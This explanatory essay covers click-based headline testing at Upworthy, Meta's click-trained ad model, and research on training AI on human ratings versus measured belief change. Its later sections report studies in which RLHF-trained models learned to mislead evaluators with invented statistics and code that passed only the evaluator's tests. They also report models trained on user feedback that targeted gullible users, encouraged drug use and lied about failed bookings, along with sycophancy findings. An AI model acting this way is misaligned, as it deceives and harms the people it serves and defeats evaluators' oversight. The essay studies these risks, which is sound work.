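The best-known user of this method was Upworthy, a website founded in 2012 that spread its stories through social media and presented itself as a source of positive news. At its peak, it reached more people than the New York Times. Its editors commonly had to write 25 headlines for a story and then tested the most promising ones, according to *Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023).

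Upworthy became known for the curiosity-gap headline, which hints at a story but leaves out the part readers most want to know. Banerjee and Urminsky (2021), in an early draft of *The Language That Drives Engagement*, describe one technique for such headlines, called forward reference. In "This is what happened when he said sorry!", readers have to open the article to learn what "this" is and who "he" is. They add that a curiosity gap attracts only people who expect to like the answer.

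One Upworthy test compared four headlines for a story about a little girl and five cartoons. In the winning headline, the writer knew which one "she" would pick, "But It Still Crushed Me", with no mention of a child or a cartoon. Of the people who saw it, 1.10% clicked, compared with 0.66% for the least successful headline, in which the writer promised that the girl's comments on the cartoons revealed something troubling about the world.

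Selecting by clicks can work against evidence in a way that selecting by attitude change does not, because someone who learns the main point from a headline has less reason to open the article. A charity's headline stating that $25 can prevent a case of blindness gives readers a reason to donate before they click. "The $25 decision I'll never forget" gives them no reason to donate, but it may well get more clicks. In tests of persuasion, by contrast, messages that state their conclusion explicitly tend to do slightly better.

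Vague headlines don't always win, though. In another Upworthy test, a headline about being raped at work and silenced by a boss had a click rate of 0.92%, while a vague appeal to people who support the troops had 0.21%. The winner was both more disturbing and more informative, so the test can't show which of the two mattered.

### Negative words in Upworthy's headlines

Robertson and colleagues had access to 22,743 of Upworthy's randomized trials, which covered about 105,000 variants. People saw these variants more than 370 million times and clicked on them about 5.7 million times. The researchers settled their hypotheses on a smaller sample before they received the main data. Many trials varied only the picture, so they analyzed the 12,448 that compared different headlines, about four per trial.

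The researchers counted the positive and negative words in each headline, using standard word lists. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word raised the click-through rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word lowered it by 1.0%. These are relative changes, so at the average click-through rate of 1.39%, one more negative word adds roughly three clicks for every 10,000 people who see the headline.

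An effect of that size rarely decides a test. The average headline in the analysis got about 3,800 views and 52 clicks, and chance alone typically shifts that click count by about 7. If two headlines were identical except for one extra negative word, the more negative one would win about 55% of the time. Over thousands of tests, the winners would still be slightly more negative than the losers on average. Even so, positive words were a little more common than negative ones in the headlines Upworthy tested.

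The researchers expected sadness, fear and anger to attract clicks and joy to reduce them. Sadness and joy had the expected effects, but fear reduced clicks and anger had no detectable effect. The researchers suggest that fear and anger may matter more for sharing, which other people can see, than for clicking, which is private. Headline length had a larger effect than negativity. A typical difference in length changed the odds of a click by about 4%, compared with 1.5% for a typical difference in the proportion of negative words. Length may matter because longer headlines contain more information, or only because they have more room to arouse curiosity.

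Reiss and Roggenkamp (2025), in *A Comment on "Negativity Drives Online News Consumption"*, reproduced both main results and then used two language models to rate how positive or negative the headlines were. Negative headlines still got more clicks, but positive ones no longer got fewer. Word lists can misclassify a headline because they don't account for context. The second most common "positive" word in the archive was "pretty", which often means "fairly".

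The 2.3% figure also can't be attributed entirely to the negative word, because Upworthy randomized whole headlines. *Causal text* points out that headlines in such tests often differ by more than one word. Robertson and colleagues adjusted for length and complexity, but negative headlines may differ in other ways they didn't measure.

A negative word in a headline can also attract readers for rational reasons. All the headlines in a test led to the same article but told readers different things about it. If the article is about a rape, a headline that uses the word describes the article more accurately than one that doesn't, and readers who want to know about serious problems have good reason to choose it.

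### The fault in the archive

The researchers who published Upworthy's tests later found that some of them may not have been properly randomized. *Correction to the Upworthy Research Archive*, by Le Quere and Ebersole, reports 7,004 affected tests, or 22% of the total, run between June 2013 and January 2014. The likely cause was a cache, which stores copies of web pages to cope with heavy traffic. It seems to have shown everyone the page with one headline until that copy expired, then done the same with the next headline. People who saw different headlines would then have visited at different times, and evening visitors may click more than morning ones whatever the headline.

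Matias (2024), one of the archive's publishers, reports that seven research teams repeated their analyses without the suspect tests. None of their findings changed materially, and those on negative words were nearly identical. Another team had compared 24,333 pairs of headlines and found that headlines with "I", "she" or "they" got more clicks, while headlines with "we" got fewer. Those results also held without the suspect tests. The advantage of "she" and "they" is consistent with forward reference attracting clicks, although a pronoun can also refer to someone the headline has already named.

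### No average advantage across 398 sites

*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, a much broader study of more than 150,000 headline experiments on 398 news platforms around the world, reached a different result. On average, negative wording had no detectable effect on clicks, but its effect differed greatly from one platform to another. A fault in the randomization doesn't explain why this result differs.

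The researchers ran five further experiments, with 8,369 participants, to find out what explained these differences. The main factor that changed the size or direction of the effect of negative language was the reader's goal. In some of the experiments, participants imagined that they were looking for either trustworthy news or entertainment, and rated how likely they were to read articles with various headlines. When they wanted trustworthy news, negative language made them suspect that the headline was manipulative and made them less likely to read on, even when the topic was socially important. When they wanted entertainment, the same language could make a headline more appealing.

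*Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online* attributes the differences between platforms to the audiences they attract. The evidence did not support two other explanations, that the platforms covered different content or that readers expected different things from each site. The audience explanation is plausible, but applying the experiments on goals to the platforms requires an inference, because the experiments asked people what they would read, while the 398 platforms recorded what people clicked.

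The two studies are compatible if Upworthy's readers were mostly looking for entertainment. A site that spread emotional stories through social media probably attracted such readers, and a positive effect at one site is consistent with a wide range of effects that averages about zero. *Negativity Biases Online* (Noh and Soroka, 2025) provides some support for an explanation based on audiences. Noh and Soroka followed about 25,000 users of the news app SmartNews for six months and found that some people consistently favoured negative news more than others did.

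Timing may also matter. Upworthy ran its tests from 2013 to 2015, and its headlines got fewer clicks as the site aged. Robertson and colleagues think this may be because the style was no longer new. Readers who have since learned to recognise it may now treat it as a warning. The broader study doesn't rule out a small general advantage for negative tone. When its analysis let the effect vary between sites, the average effect was slightly positive and about as large as its standard error.

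Differences between sites matter more for selection than the average across sites, because the same testing procedure would favour grim headlines on one site and calm ones on another. A campaign's tests might similarly favour anger in one election and not in the next. Calm headlines could still be exploiting a cognitive bias if they win because restrained wording looks trustworthy.

### Group identity and unexpected levers

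*Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption* (Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) analysed 43,932 Upworthy headlines for negative language and mentions of social groups. Negative language alone raised the click rate by 4.3%, mentioning a social group alone raised it by 5.9%, and the two together raised it by 9.9%, close to the sum of the separate effects.

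Clicks rose by 14.1% when the negativity was about an out-group, a group the reader doesn't belong to, but by only 1.6% when it was about the reader's own group. These headlines come from the same archive, so the figures may not apply to other sites. *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* reports a similar pattern for sharing. Users were more inclined to share negative political articles when these were about opposing groups, although the effect of negativity again varied by site and platform.

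Disparaging an out-group was also one of the few cues associated with more belief change in Google DeepMind's conversations, so it seems more likely than sadness to affect both attention and attitudes. But Coppock's work on group cues suggests that such a headline could shift the attitudes of the disparaged group's members in the opposite direction.

In the published version of their paper, Banerjee and Urminsky (2025) collected headline features that psychologists and marketers had recommended, checked with human judges that their software measured them properly, and tested their effects on clicks in thousands of Upworthy's experiments. The features affected clicks overall, but earlier research and industry advice often failed to predict the direction. A publisher that banned the tricks experts expect to work might therefore ban some that reduce clicks.

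This result also counts against a strongly optimistic view of readers. According to their 2021 draft, if people processed every cue rationally and stopped visiting sites that misled them, the wording of an article's headline shouldn't affect clicks. Wording does affect clicks, so at least some readers fall short of that ideal. But the ideal is so demanding that we can infer little about how far short they fall.

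### Changing the metric

Facebook responded to clickbait by changing how it ranked articles. Robertson and colleagues write that it introduced new policies for its algorithm in response to Upworthy's success, and *Readers perceive question-based headlines more negatively, study shows* mentions an announcement that the company would penalise news organisations for posting clickbait headlines.

Even so, very emotional language and heavy use of pronouns and question words, once warning signs of clickbait, are now common in quality media, according to the Max Planck Society's *Journalism*. Philipp-Lorenz Spreen, one of the researchers, warns that readers may find it harder to tell serious sources from manipulative ones. Headline style has become a less reliable sign of the source, as in the causal form of Goodhart's law.

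A platform can also select for reading time instead of clicks. Reading time should be harder to inflate with a misleading headline, because disappointed readers leave. The American Marketing Association's *The Challenge of Keeping an Audience Engaged* (2023) describes a study of what keeps people reading. Anxious, exciting and hopeful language encouraged them to continue, and sad language discouraged them. The researchers attribute this to how aroused and uncertain each emotion makes people feel.

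| Emotion in the text | Effect on clicks at Upworthy | Effect on continued reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sadness | More clicks | Less reading |
| Fear or anxiety | Fewer clicks | More reading |
| Joy, or hope and excitement | Fewer clicks | More reading |

The comparison is rough, because one study measured headlines and the other measured articles, and fear is not quite the same as anxiety. But it suggests that switching from clicks to reading time could leave a site with fewer sad stories and more anxious ones, without necessarily making its articles more informative. Language that was easier to process also kept people reading, so the new metric could favour that too.

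The Max Planck researchers say platforms should consider other measures if reading time also harms content, and mention an emerging metric called "deeply read". A platform could also ask readers afterwards whether an article was worth their time. This would penalise headlines that promise more than the article delivers. But like ratings of persuasiveness, it might favour articles that tell readers they are right.

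### A language model trained on advert clicks

Upworthy's editors had to think of every headline they tested. A language model trained on clicks can apply what it learned from past tests to new text. *Natural Language Generation for Advertising* (2023) describes many earlier attempts to do this with adverts. In one, researchers paired adverts whose click rates differed by more than 10% and trained a system to rewrite the weaker advert as the stronger one.

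Meta has used the method on Facebook. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes AdLlama, a model that suggests new versions of an advertiser's text. The advertiser can use up to five versions of an advert, and Meta's delivery system favours those that perform best.

The researchers trained AdLlama using data from past tests in which advertisers compared versions of an advert that differed only in their text. They formed about 7 million pairs of these texts and trained a reward model to predict which text in each pair had the higher click-through rate. The reward model was right about 57% of the time on pairs not used in training, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the language model to write texts that the reward model scored highly, with a penalty for moving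 too far from the original model.

A ten-week trial in early 2024 compared AdLlama with a model that had only learned to imitate good adverts. The trial randomly gave 34,849 American advertisers access to one of the two models, and they created about 640,000 versions of adverts. Advertisers with AdLlama had a click-through rate of roughly 3.3%, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7%. The 95% confidence interval for that increase runs from about 1% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain.

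Better wording may not account for all of the increase in clicks. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their ads, perhaps because they liked its suggestions more. That gave Meta's delivery system more texts to choose from, which would raise clicks even if the average text were no better.

Jiang and colleagues say little about how training changed the texts. The model tended to write longer ones, so they penalized length. With too much training, the reward model's scores kept rising while the texts became repetitive or irrelevant. Those texts probably exploited errors in the reward model rather than weaknesses in Facebook users, since few people would click on an advert because it repeated itself. To avoid such texts, the researchers monitored training with a second reward model, asked a few people which texts they preferred, and stopped at an earlier version.

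The AdLlama paper does not analyse whether the adverts became more emotional, more urgent or less accurate, so the experiment shows that training on clicks produces more clicks, but not which features were responsible. AdLlama started from an imitation model trained on rewrites that followed instructions such as "empathize" and "pose as a question". Reinforcement learning could have made some of these techniques more common, or favoured clearer product descriptions.

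AdLlama was also a fairly mild case of optimization. It learned from human-written adverts in a single round, and an advertiser had to approve every text before anyone saw it. Jiang and colleagues suggest training the model further on the results of its own adverts, which might produce formats no advertiser had tried. That would strengthen the selection and make it more important to check what the new formats had in common.

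### From clicks to attitudes

For advertisers, clicks are a proxy for purchases. Meta's researchers would rather have trained on purchases, but purchases are too rare to give a reliable score for each text. Clicks are an even less direct proxy for attitude change, because people click before they have read the article. They may open it out of curiosity, or to see how wrong it is, and leave with the same opinion.

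Suppose 100,000 people see a link to the charity's trachoma appeal. A plain headline gets 1,000 of them to read it, and their attitudes to giving rise by 4 points on average. A curiosity-gap headline gets 1,500 people to read the same appeal, but some feel tricked, and the average rise is only 2 points. A test based on clicks would pick the second headline, although it produces 3,000 points of attitude change in total and the first produces 4,000. If the second headline's average rise were 3 points, the click counts would be the same, but it would produce 4,500 points and be the more persuasive choice too.

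The evidence from Upworthy and Meta therefore shows that selection can find features that attract attention, including some that add nothing to the reasons in an article or advert. To test whether selection can also find such features that change attitudes, researchers need to measure people's opinions after they read the message.

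## AI systems trained on people's ratings

The easiest way to estimate how persuasive a message is would be to ask readers how convincing they found it, which requires no control group or measurement of attitudes. Health campaigns often choose adverts this way, and AI companies train language models on people's judgements of the models' answers, but neither practice measures whether anyone's beliefs changed.

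### Ratings and actual effects

In 2018, Daniel O'Keefe reviewed 151 pairs of messages for which researchers had both ratings and measured effects. The message that people rated as more persuasive was more effective in 58% of pairs, which is not significantly better than chance.

If ratings and effects both vary normally across messages, ratings that identify the more effective of two messages 58% of the time have a correlation of about 0.25 with effects. A charity that picked the highest-rated of its twenty appeals would get only about a quarter of the gain it could get by measuring effects without error. Its choice would mostly favour whatever else raises ratings. O'Keefe's direct estimate of the correlation was even lower, averaging −0.05 across 35 studies.

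These figures may slightly understate how accurate the ratings were, because the measured effects were noisy too. Most of the differences that O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed were small, so even someone who knew which message was better would often disagree with a test's result, as in the rhyming slogan example.

Researchers who use ratings in health campaigns disagreed with O'Keefe. Davis and Duke (2018), in *Evidence of the real-world effectiveness of public health media campaigns*, argued that the campaigns' success supports using ratings to plan them. But a successful campaign shows only that the chosen adverts worked, not that they worked better than the rejected ones would have.

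Defenders of ratings also cite a meta-analysis of 40 results, *The relationship between the perceived and actual effectiveness of persuasive messages*, which found a correlation of 0.41 between how effective people thought a message was and their attitudes. They also cite six long-term studies of anti-smoking messages, in which people who gave higher ratings were somewhat more likely to quit. O'Keefe accepted this kind of evidence in 2018 but later rejected it, because it compares people, and people running a campaign need to compare messages.

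Suppose the charity tests two appeals on a mixture of regular donors and people who rarely give. Regular donors rate the first appeal 8.5 out of 10 and give $10, while the others rate it 3.5 and give $1. Everyone rates the second appeal half a point lower but gives 50 cents more. Ratings and donations are strongly correlated across people, because those who give high ratings donate far more. Yet if the charity chose by ratings, it would pick the appeal that raises less money.

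O'Keefe suggests that, similarly, smokers who are already preparing to quit like anti-smoking adverts and later quit, while committed smokers do neither. Ratings would then predict quitting even if the adverts had no effect.

Measured attitudes seem to be a better guide to which message will change behaviour. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compared results from 317 studies of 22 ways to vary a message, and found that the relative effects of different versions were very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. A charity that can't wait to see who donates can therefore learn a lot by measuring people's attitudes after they read each appeal.

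### Language models as judges

Researchers increasingly ask language models to do the rating, which is even cheaper. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite counterarguments and mark the replies that changed their view. The researchers matched each of 3,016 successful replies with an unsuccessful one to the same post, then showed the models one reply at a time and asked whether it had changed the poster's view.

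The models were right 54% to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some accepted far too many replies and others rejected too many, but the models agreed with one another much more than with people. Both people and models favoured longer replies and replies with links. People were also more likely to report a change of mind when a reply introduced new material or used definite words such as "certainly". Definite words made no detectable difference to the models, which preferred replies that stayed close to the original post. The models also gave less weight to emotional appeals than people did, and more weight to signs of credibility.

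Selecting messages with these judges would therefore favour somewhat different features than selecting with people. The human verdicts are also imperfect, because posters themselves report when a reply has persuaded them, and people on that forum have volunteered to be persuaded.

*Ψ-Bench* (2026) reports a better result. Its model judge gave higher scores to responses that had shifted a user's viewpoint than to those that had not, and the two sets of scores were well separated. But the judge may have had an easier task. The researchers did not score effectiveness in a second dataset because that dataset lacked people's follow-up reactions, which suggests that the judge was normally given those reactions. It is much easier to recognise a change of mind from someone's reply than to predict it from the argument.

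The choice of test also affects how persuasive a model appears. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026), in *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, ran nine automated tests of persuasion on the same fifteen models. Whether two tests ranked the models similarly seemed to depend more on their tasks than on their scoring methods. A low score could also mean that a model was unwilling, rather than unable, to persuade.

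### Training on approval

Developers train most chatbots with *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). This works like Meta's training on advert clicks, except that the reward model predicts which answers people will prefer or rate highly.

Raters' approval measures how persuasive an answer is, because they approve an answer when it has convinced them that it is good. Being right is a dependable way to convince them when they can easily check the answer, but when they can't, an answer that only looks right will earn the same reward.

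Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, gave early evidence that training on people's ratings can teach a model to mislead them. They trained small language models on two tasks. In the first, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice, and human evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the second, the model wrote a computer program, and evaluators had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who knew how to program, and they earned more when they were right.

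For the questions, the researchers used either a reward model trained on people's judgements of similar arguments or one trained on general preferences between chatbot answers. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, which imitated how the students checked code.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs accepted before training | Wrong outputs accepted after training |
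|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general preferences | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely improved in any of the three cases. Carelessness doesn't explain the evaluators' errors, because they used all three minutes on the questions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

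Wen and colleagues compared the outputs of the original and trained models. Both invented evidence, but the original's was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical. The trained model made up a convincing passage of economic statistics, which one evaluator cited as a reason to agree. It also picked out fragments of the story that supported the wrong answer, and stopped contradicting itself halfway through an argument. A logical check would catch the invented statistics but would probably miss a true quotation taken out of context.

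The programs became harder to read, although research on fluency might suggest the opposite. Obscure writing can be an advantage when readers are looking for mistakes. Here, evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on a few simple tests of their own. In one example, the trained model's program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the full set. The original model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but often failed the evaluator's first test.

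### A fault in the training

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later reported serious problems in the code. The stories averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), but the training program cut them off after fewer than 500. Chandna and colleagues estimated that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories did not contain enough information to answer the question. The reward models were not given the story at all, so they could reward an argument only for sounding right.

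Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with general preferences, this time giving the full story to both the reward model and a newer language model, which they let reason before answering. The language model's accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they removed the full story but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the story accounts for much of the improvement.

The critics did not rerun the other question-answering experiment or repeat the tests with human evaluators. They found that the training program for the programming task had cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, but they did not run a corrected version. Their criticism changes the explanation for why human evaluators accepted more wrong answers after the training, not the fact that they did, because a model can learn to be convincing even when it cannot learn to answer correctly.

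Wen and colleagues defended the set-up as realistic in a reply published in *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF?* They said shortening texts is common in training software, and that human judges with little time can't check a long article either. The second point is stronger, but a judge who can check only part of an article is still better placed than one who has never seen it.

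The two sets of results fit the earlier model of evidence and levers, because selection can act on little besides presentation when the scorer has no access to the story. The experiment is therefore most relevant to claims that raters have no practical way to check, such as a cure rate in an unpublished trial.

### A few susceptible users

Developers can also train a model on feedback from its users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot's answers. This feedback is free, but users may have more personal reasons than paid raters to reward an answer.

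In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, on ratings from simulated users. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model to produce more replies like the best-rated ones and fewer like the worst.

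In one setting, users described a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and rewarded replies that encouraged it. In a second, they discussed political opinions and rewarded agreement. In a third, they asked for help with bookings that failed because of a technical error they couldn't see. In the fourth, they asked whether to do something harmful. Those who did it had a good experience and tended to rate the rest of the conversation higher.

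Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The model told a recovering addict to take a small dose of heroin before a stressful evening, and told other users that failed bookings had succeeded. When users were undecided about a harmful action, it learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made them more likely to go ahead.

Williams and colleagues then made only 2% of users in the temptation setting susceptible and gave the model notes about each user's character. It learned to encourage harmful behaviour in the susceptible users and give the others appropriate advice. In one comparison, two users reported the same outbursts of temper at work and at home. The model praised one, described in the notes as independent, for recognising the harm and offered to help him find the cause. It told the other, described as gullible, that his staff and family were to blame.

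A model that adapts to each user can learn tactics that would fail if everyone received the same message. Suppose flattery gains a point with each of the 2 susceptible users in every 100 and loses a point with each of the other 98. Flattering everyone would lose 96 points overall, so the message would fail an ordinary test. A model that can recognise the two susceptible users can flatter only them, gaining 2 points and avoiding the loss. The average effect of a lever, which most of the experiments in earlier sections measured, can therefore be a poor guide to what a personalised system will learn.

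The researchers next used a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove conversations it classified as harmful from the training data, trying several sets of instructions. This often reduced the harm, but no version worked well in every setting. In the booking setting, the filtered model stopped lying about failed bookings and began talking users out of booking instead. One user asked about a film festival and mentioned worrying about subtitles. After an error, the model agreed that subtitles could be tiring and suggested trying a shorter film first. Both statements are defensible, so a filter that looks for false claims would find little to reject.

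Mixing standard safety examples into the training did not help much, even when they made up 75% of the data. It improved the model's scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language, but those tests had mostly failed to detect the harmful models. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored about the same on them as the original.

Williams and colleagues wrote the instructions that made the simulated users reward bad replies, so the experiment can't show how many real users would. It does show that a model needs little of this feedback to learn to give bad replies when it can tell which users will reward them.

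### Length, confidence and flattery

Research suggests that real raters have similar but milder preferences. Wen and colleagues cite separate studies in which people approved flawed answers that were assertive, flattering or long. They also describe a model that learned to write longer, lower-quality answers when trained on votes from the question-and-answer site StackExchange.

It is hard to tell whether length persuades by exploiting a bias, because a longer answer may contain more information. In Chen and colleagues' data from ChangeMyView, a reply's length was the strongest predictor of whether it changed the poster's mind.

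*The Polite Liar* (2025) argues that raters often prefer a confident but slightly wrong answer to an accurate one with caveats, because the confident answer seems more complete. Training a model on these preferences would teach it to leave out caveats.

The best evidence is for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, especially by agreeing with them. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), Sharma and colleagues found that raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs, and that training on such preferences sometimes sacrificed truth for agreement. The same paper mentions a later finding that models endorse whichever side of a moral conflict the user presents, which makes their approval almost useless as evidence of who is right.

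Even a small preference for agreement among raters can have a large effect when training is strong. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) represents the strength of training by a number, β, with higher values pushing the model further towards high-scoring answers. Under the standard formula for this kind of training, if agreeing with a user's false belief scores d points more than correcting it, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βd). Suppose the original model agrees 20% of the time and d stays at 0.5. The trained model would agree 29% of the time when β is 1, 65% when β is 4 and 97% when β is 10.

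The strong version of the bias-exploitation thesis predicts this pattern, but the pattern depends on the sign of d. If raters notice false agreement and mark it down, then under the same formula false agreement becomes rarer as training gets stronger.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) measured subtler changes. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's responses got the top rating for satisfaction, a 48% increase. In a test called Marketplace, the model also produced more empty rhetoric, vague wording, unverified claims and *paltering*, which means misleading people with true statements.

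In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it made the model excessively flattering. OpenAI later said it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which may have weakened other signals that limited flattery. The company had made several changes at once, so the episode doesn't show how much the ratings contributed. Still, a developer may discover such a problem only after it has reached a widely used product.

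### What each signal rewards

A developer can train a reward model to predict measured belief change instead of approval. The two signals should favour different persuasive techniques, but nobody seems to have compared them on the same messages with everything else held constant.

| Feature of a message | Training on ratings | Training on measured belief change |
|---|---|---|
| Tells readers they are already right | Rewarded | Rewarded only if it makes them easier to move |
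| Looks thorough and well organised | Rewarded even if nobody changes their mind | Rewarded only if it changes minds |
| Uses pressure that readers notice and resent | Usually penalised | Rewarded if it works anyway |
| Uses a lever that readers don't notice | Rewarded if it improves their impression | Rewarded if it changes minds |
| Gives an unwelcome but relevant fact | May be penalised | Rewarded if readers accept it |

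Raters are asked to judge a message, so they can reward it for looking like a good argument even if it didn't change their views. Someone can give an essay on a flat tax a high mark for its clear structure, many sources and fair tone without supporting the tax any more than before. Most people also have ideas about what a persuasive message looks like, and can apply them to a message that had no effect on them. A message can also have an effect without earning a higher rating, as with the four finalists in Schwitzgebel's contest that raised more money than the physics passage but weren't rated significantly higher.

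A rating measures persuasion more closely when it records whether the evaluator believes a claim. Wen and colleagues asked evaluators whether an answer was correct, so a model that won their approval had changed what they believed about that answer. Asking which reply users prefer measures belief much less closely, and a thumbs-up can mean little more than that the user enjoyed the conversation.

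Suppose the charity writes three appeals to people who don't donate. The first praises their generosity. It is rated 8 out of 10 on average and raises their attitude to giving by 1 point. The second explains that their main reason for not giving rests on a mistake about costs. It is rated 5 and raises attitudes by 4 points. The third has a distressing photograph that readers call manipulative. It is rated 3 but raises attitudes by 5 points. Training on ratings would favour the first appeal, while training on attitude change would favour the third.

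The charity could require both a decent rating and a large effect, and in this case it would choose the second appeal. But that rule removes only the persuasive tactics that readers recognise. An appeal with a good rhyme could meet both requirements, because readers may not notice the rhyme's effect on them.

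## AI replies selected by measured belief change

Measuring belief change requires asking people for their opinion before and after a message, and comparing them with people who never saw it. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, collected enough of these measurements to train a reward model. In their three experiments, 42,357 people in the UK took part a total of 76,977 times, each time talking with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions.

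Participants rated their agreement with a position from 0 to 100, exchanged between 2 and 10 messages with a model that argued for it, and then rated it again. The average conversation lasted nine minutes and moved people 9.4 points further than a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Reading a 200-word message written by GPT-4o had an effect of 6.1 points, and talking with GPT-4o had an effect about 3 points larger. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking with GPT-4o remained.

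The researchers also had GPT-4o pick out every checkable claim, 466,769 in all, and had a version with web search rate each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. On a sample of 198 messages, the claim counts and accuracy scores agreed closely with those of two professional fact-checkers. The number of checkable claims in a conversation is its *information density*.

### Choosing among candidate replies

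The researchers trained a reward model on 56,283 conversations from the first experiment to predict, from a conversation so far, how persuasive it would turn out to be. The second experiment used best-of-n selection at every turn. The persuading model wrote 12 possible replies, and the participant saw only the one that the reward model scored highest. The third experiment used the same method with 20 replies.

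Selection added 2.32 points to an effect of 7.3 in two open models that the researchers had trained only for ordinary conversation. It also added 1.15 claims per conversation and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.22 percentage points. The smaller model's effect rose from about 6 points to 9, which made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o.

Commercial models gained much less from selection, which had no detectable effect in the second experiment and added 0.80 points in the third. Their candidate replies may have been too similar for the choice to matter much, as the earlier model of evidence and levers would predict.

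The researchers also used 9,270 of the most persuasive conversations for *supervised fine-tuning*, which trains a model to imitate examples. This added only 0.26 points, which could be chance. Some of those conversations may have gone well because the participant was easy to persuade, so imitating the model's replies in them may have taught it little.

The extra claims probably explain only part of the persuasion gained through selection. When the researchers compared different instructions to the models, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 points more attitude change. At that rate, the 1.15 extra claims would account for about 0.35 of the 2.32 points. An extra claim may add more when a model states few facts to begin with, but something else in the chosen replies seems to have produced much of the gain. It could have been better facts, clearer explanations, or a non-rational influence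 such as a more confident tone. Comparing each turn's winning reply with its 11 or more losing replies would be a good way to find out, because all of them were written for the same person at the same moment.

### Eight strategies and three kinds of personalisation

The researchers randomly gave the model one of eight sets of instructions for each conversation. One told it to present plenty of facts and evidence. Four others told it to tell stories, to say that similar people agreed, to connect the position to the person's moral values (*moral reframing*), or to draw out the person's own views before arguing (*deep canvassing*). The last three gave it techniques from parliamentary debates, let it choose among all of these approaches, or simply told it to be as persuasive as possible.

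The information instructions worked best, with an effect of 10.60 points against 8.34 for the plain instructions. Compared with the plain instructions, the next-best strategy did 1.37 points better, while moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse. Information density was also highest with the information instructions. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with these instructions and fewer than 10 without them.

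This is good evidence against the idea that a model persuades best by working on people's feelings and identities. It is weaker evidence about levers in general, because the instructions changed whole conversations. For example, people may trust a reply full of statistics partly because its numbers are exact. The other strategies may also suit human persuaders better. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people may find a model less empathetic than a person, which would make deep canvassing in particular less effective.

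Information density explains an estimated 44% of the explainable differences in persuasion across all conditions, and 75% among commercial models. Across the eight strategies, the correlation between information density and persuasion was 0.77, but its 95% interval runs from 0.09 to 0.99, so its strength is very uncertain.

Personalisation increased persuasion less than many people had feared. The researchers put participants' opinions and reasons into the model's instructions, trained models on conversations containing personal details, and gave those details to the reward model. On average, these methods added 0.43 points, and none added more than 1 point in any experiment.

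Personalisation could have a small average effect but a large effect on a few people, like the susceptible users in the simulations by Williams and colleagues. If it moved 2% of participants by an extra 10 points and didn't move the rest, the average would rise by only 0.2 points.

### Why falsehood looks like a by-product

Overall, 81% of the models' claims scored above 50 for accuracy. But most of the changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

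| Change | Effect on attitudes | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selection by the reward model, open models | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Information instructions, compared with plain ones (attitudes) or all others (accuracy) | +2.29 points | −10 to −16 points in GPT-4.5 and the newer GPT-4o |
| March 2025 version of GPT-4o, compared with August 2024 | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |
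| Imitation of persuasive conversations, open models | +0.26 points (could be chance) | +4.89 points |

One explanation is that false claims are more persuasive, so anything that increases persuasion tends to produce more of them. The other is that a model prompted or trained to supply more facts runs out of ones it can state reliably and starts making errors.

Two results favour the second explanation. When the researchers told one model, Llama 3.1 405B, to use fabricated information, it was no more persuasive than with the ordinary information instructions; the estimate was 0.73 points lower, which could be chance. They also compared all the conditions in each experiment and found no sign that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims.

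The fabrication test was weak, though, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.51 percentage points. Even if false claims were much more persuasive than true ones, the effect of such a small increase on persuasion would be hard to detect. The second result is more informative, but it implies only that a false claim persuades about as well as a true one. A persuader would then have no reason to prefer falsehoods, or to avoid them if they were easier to produce.

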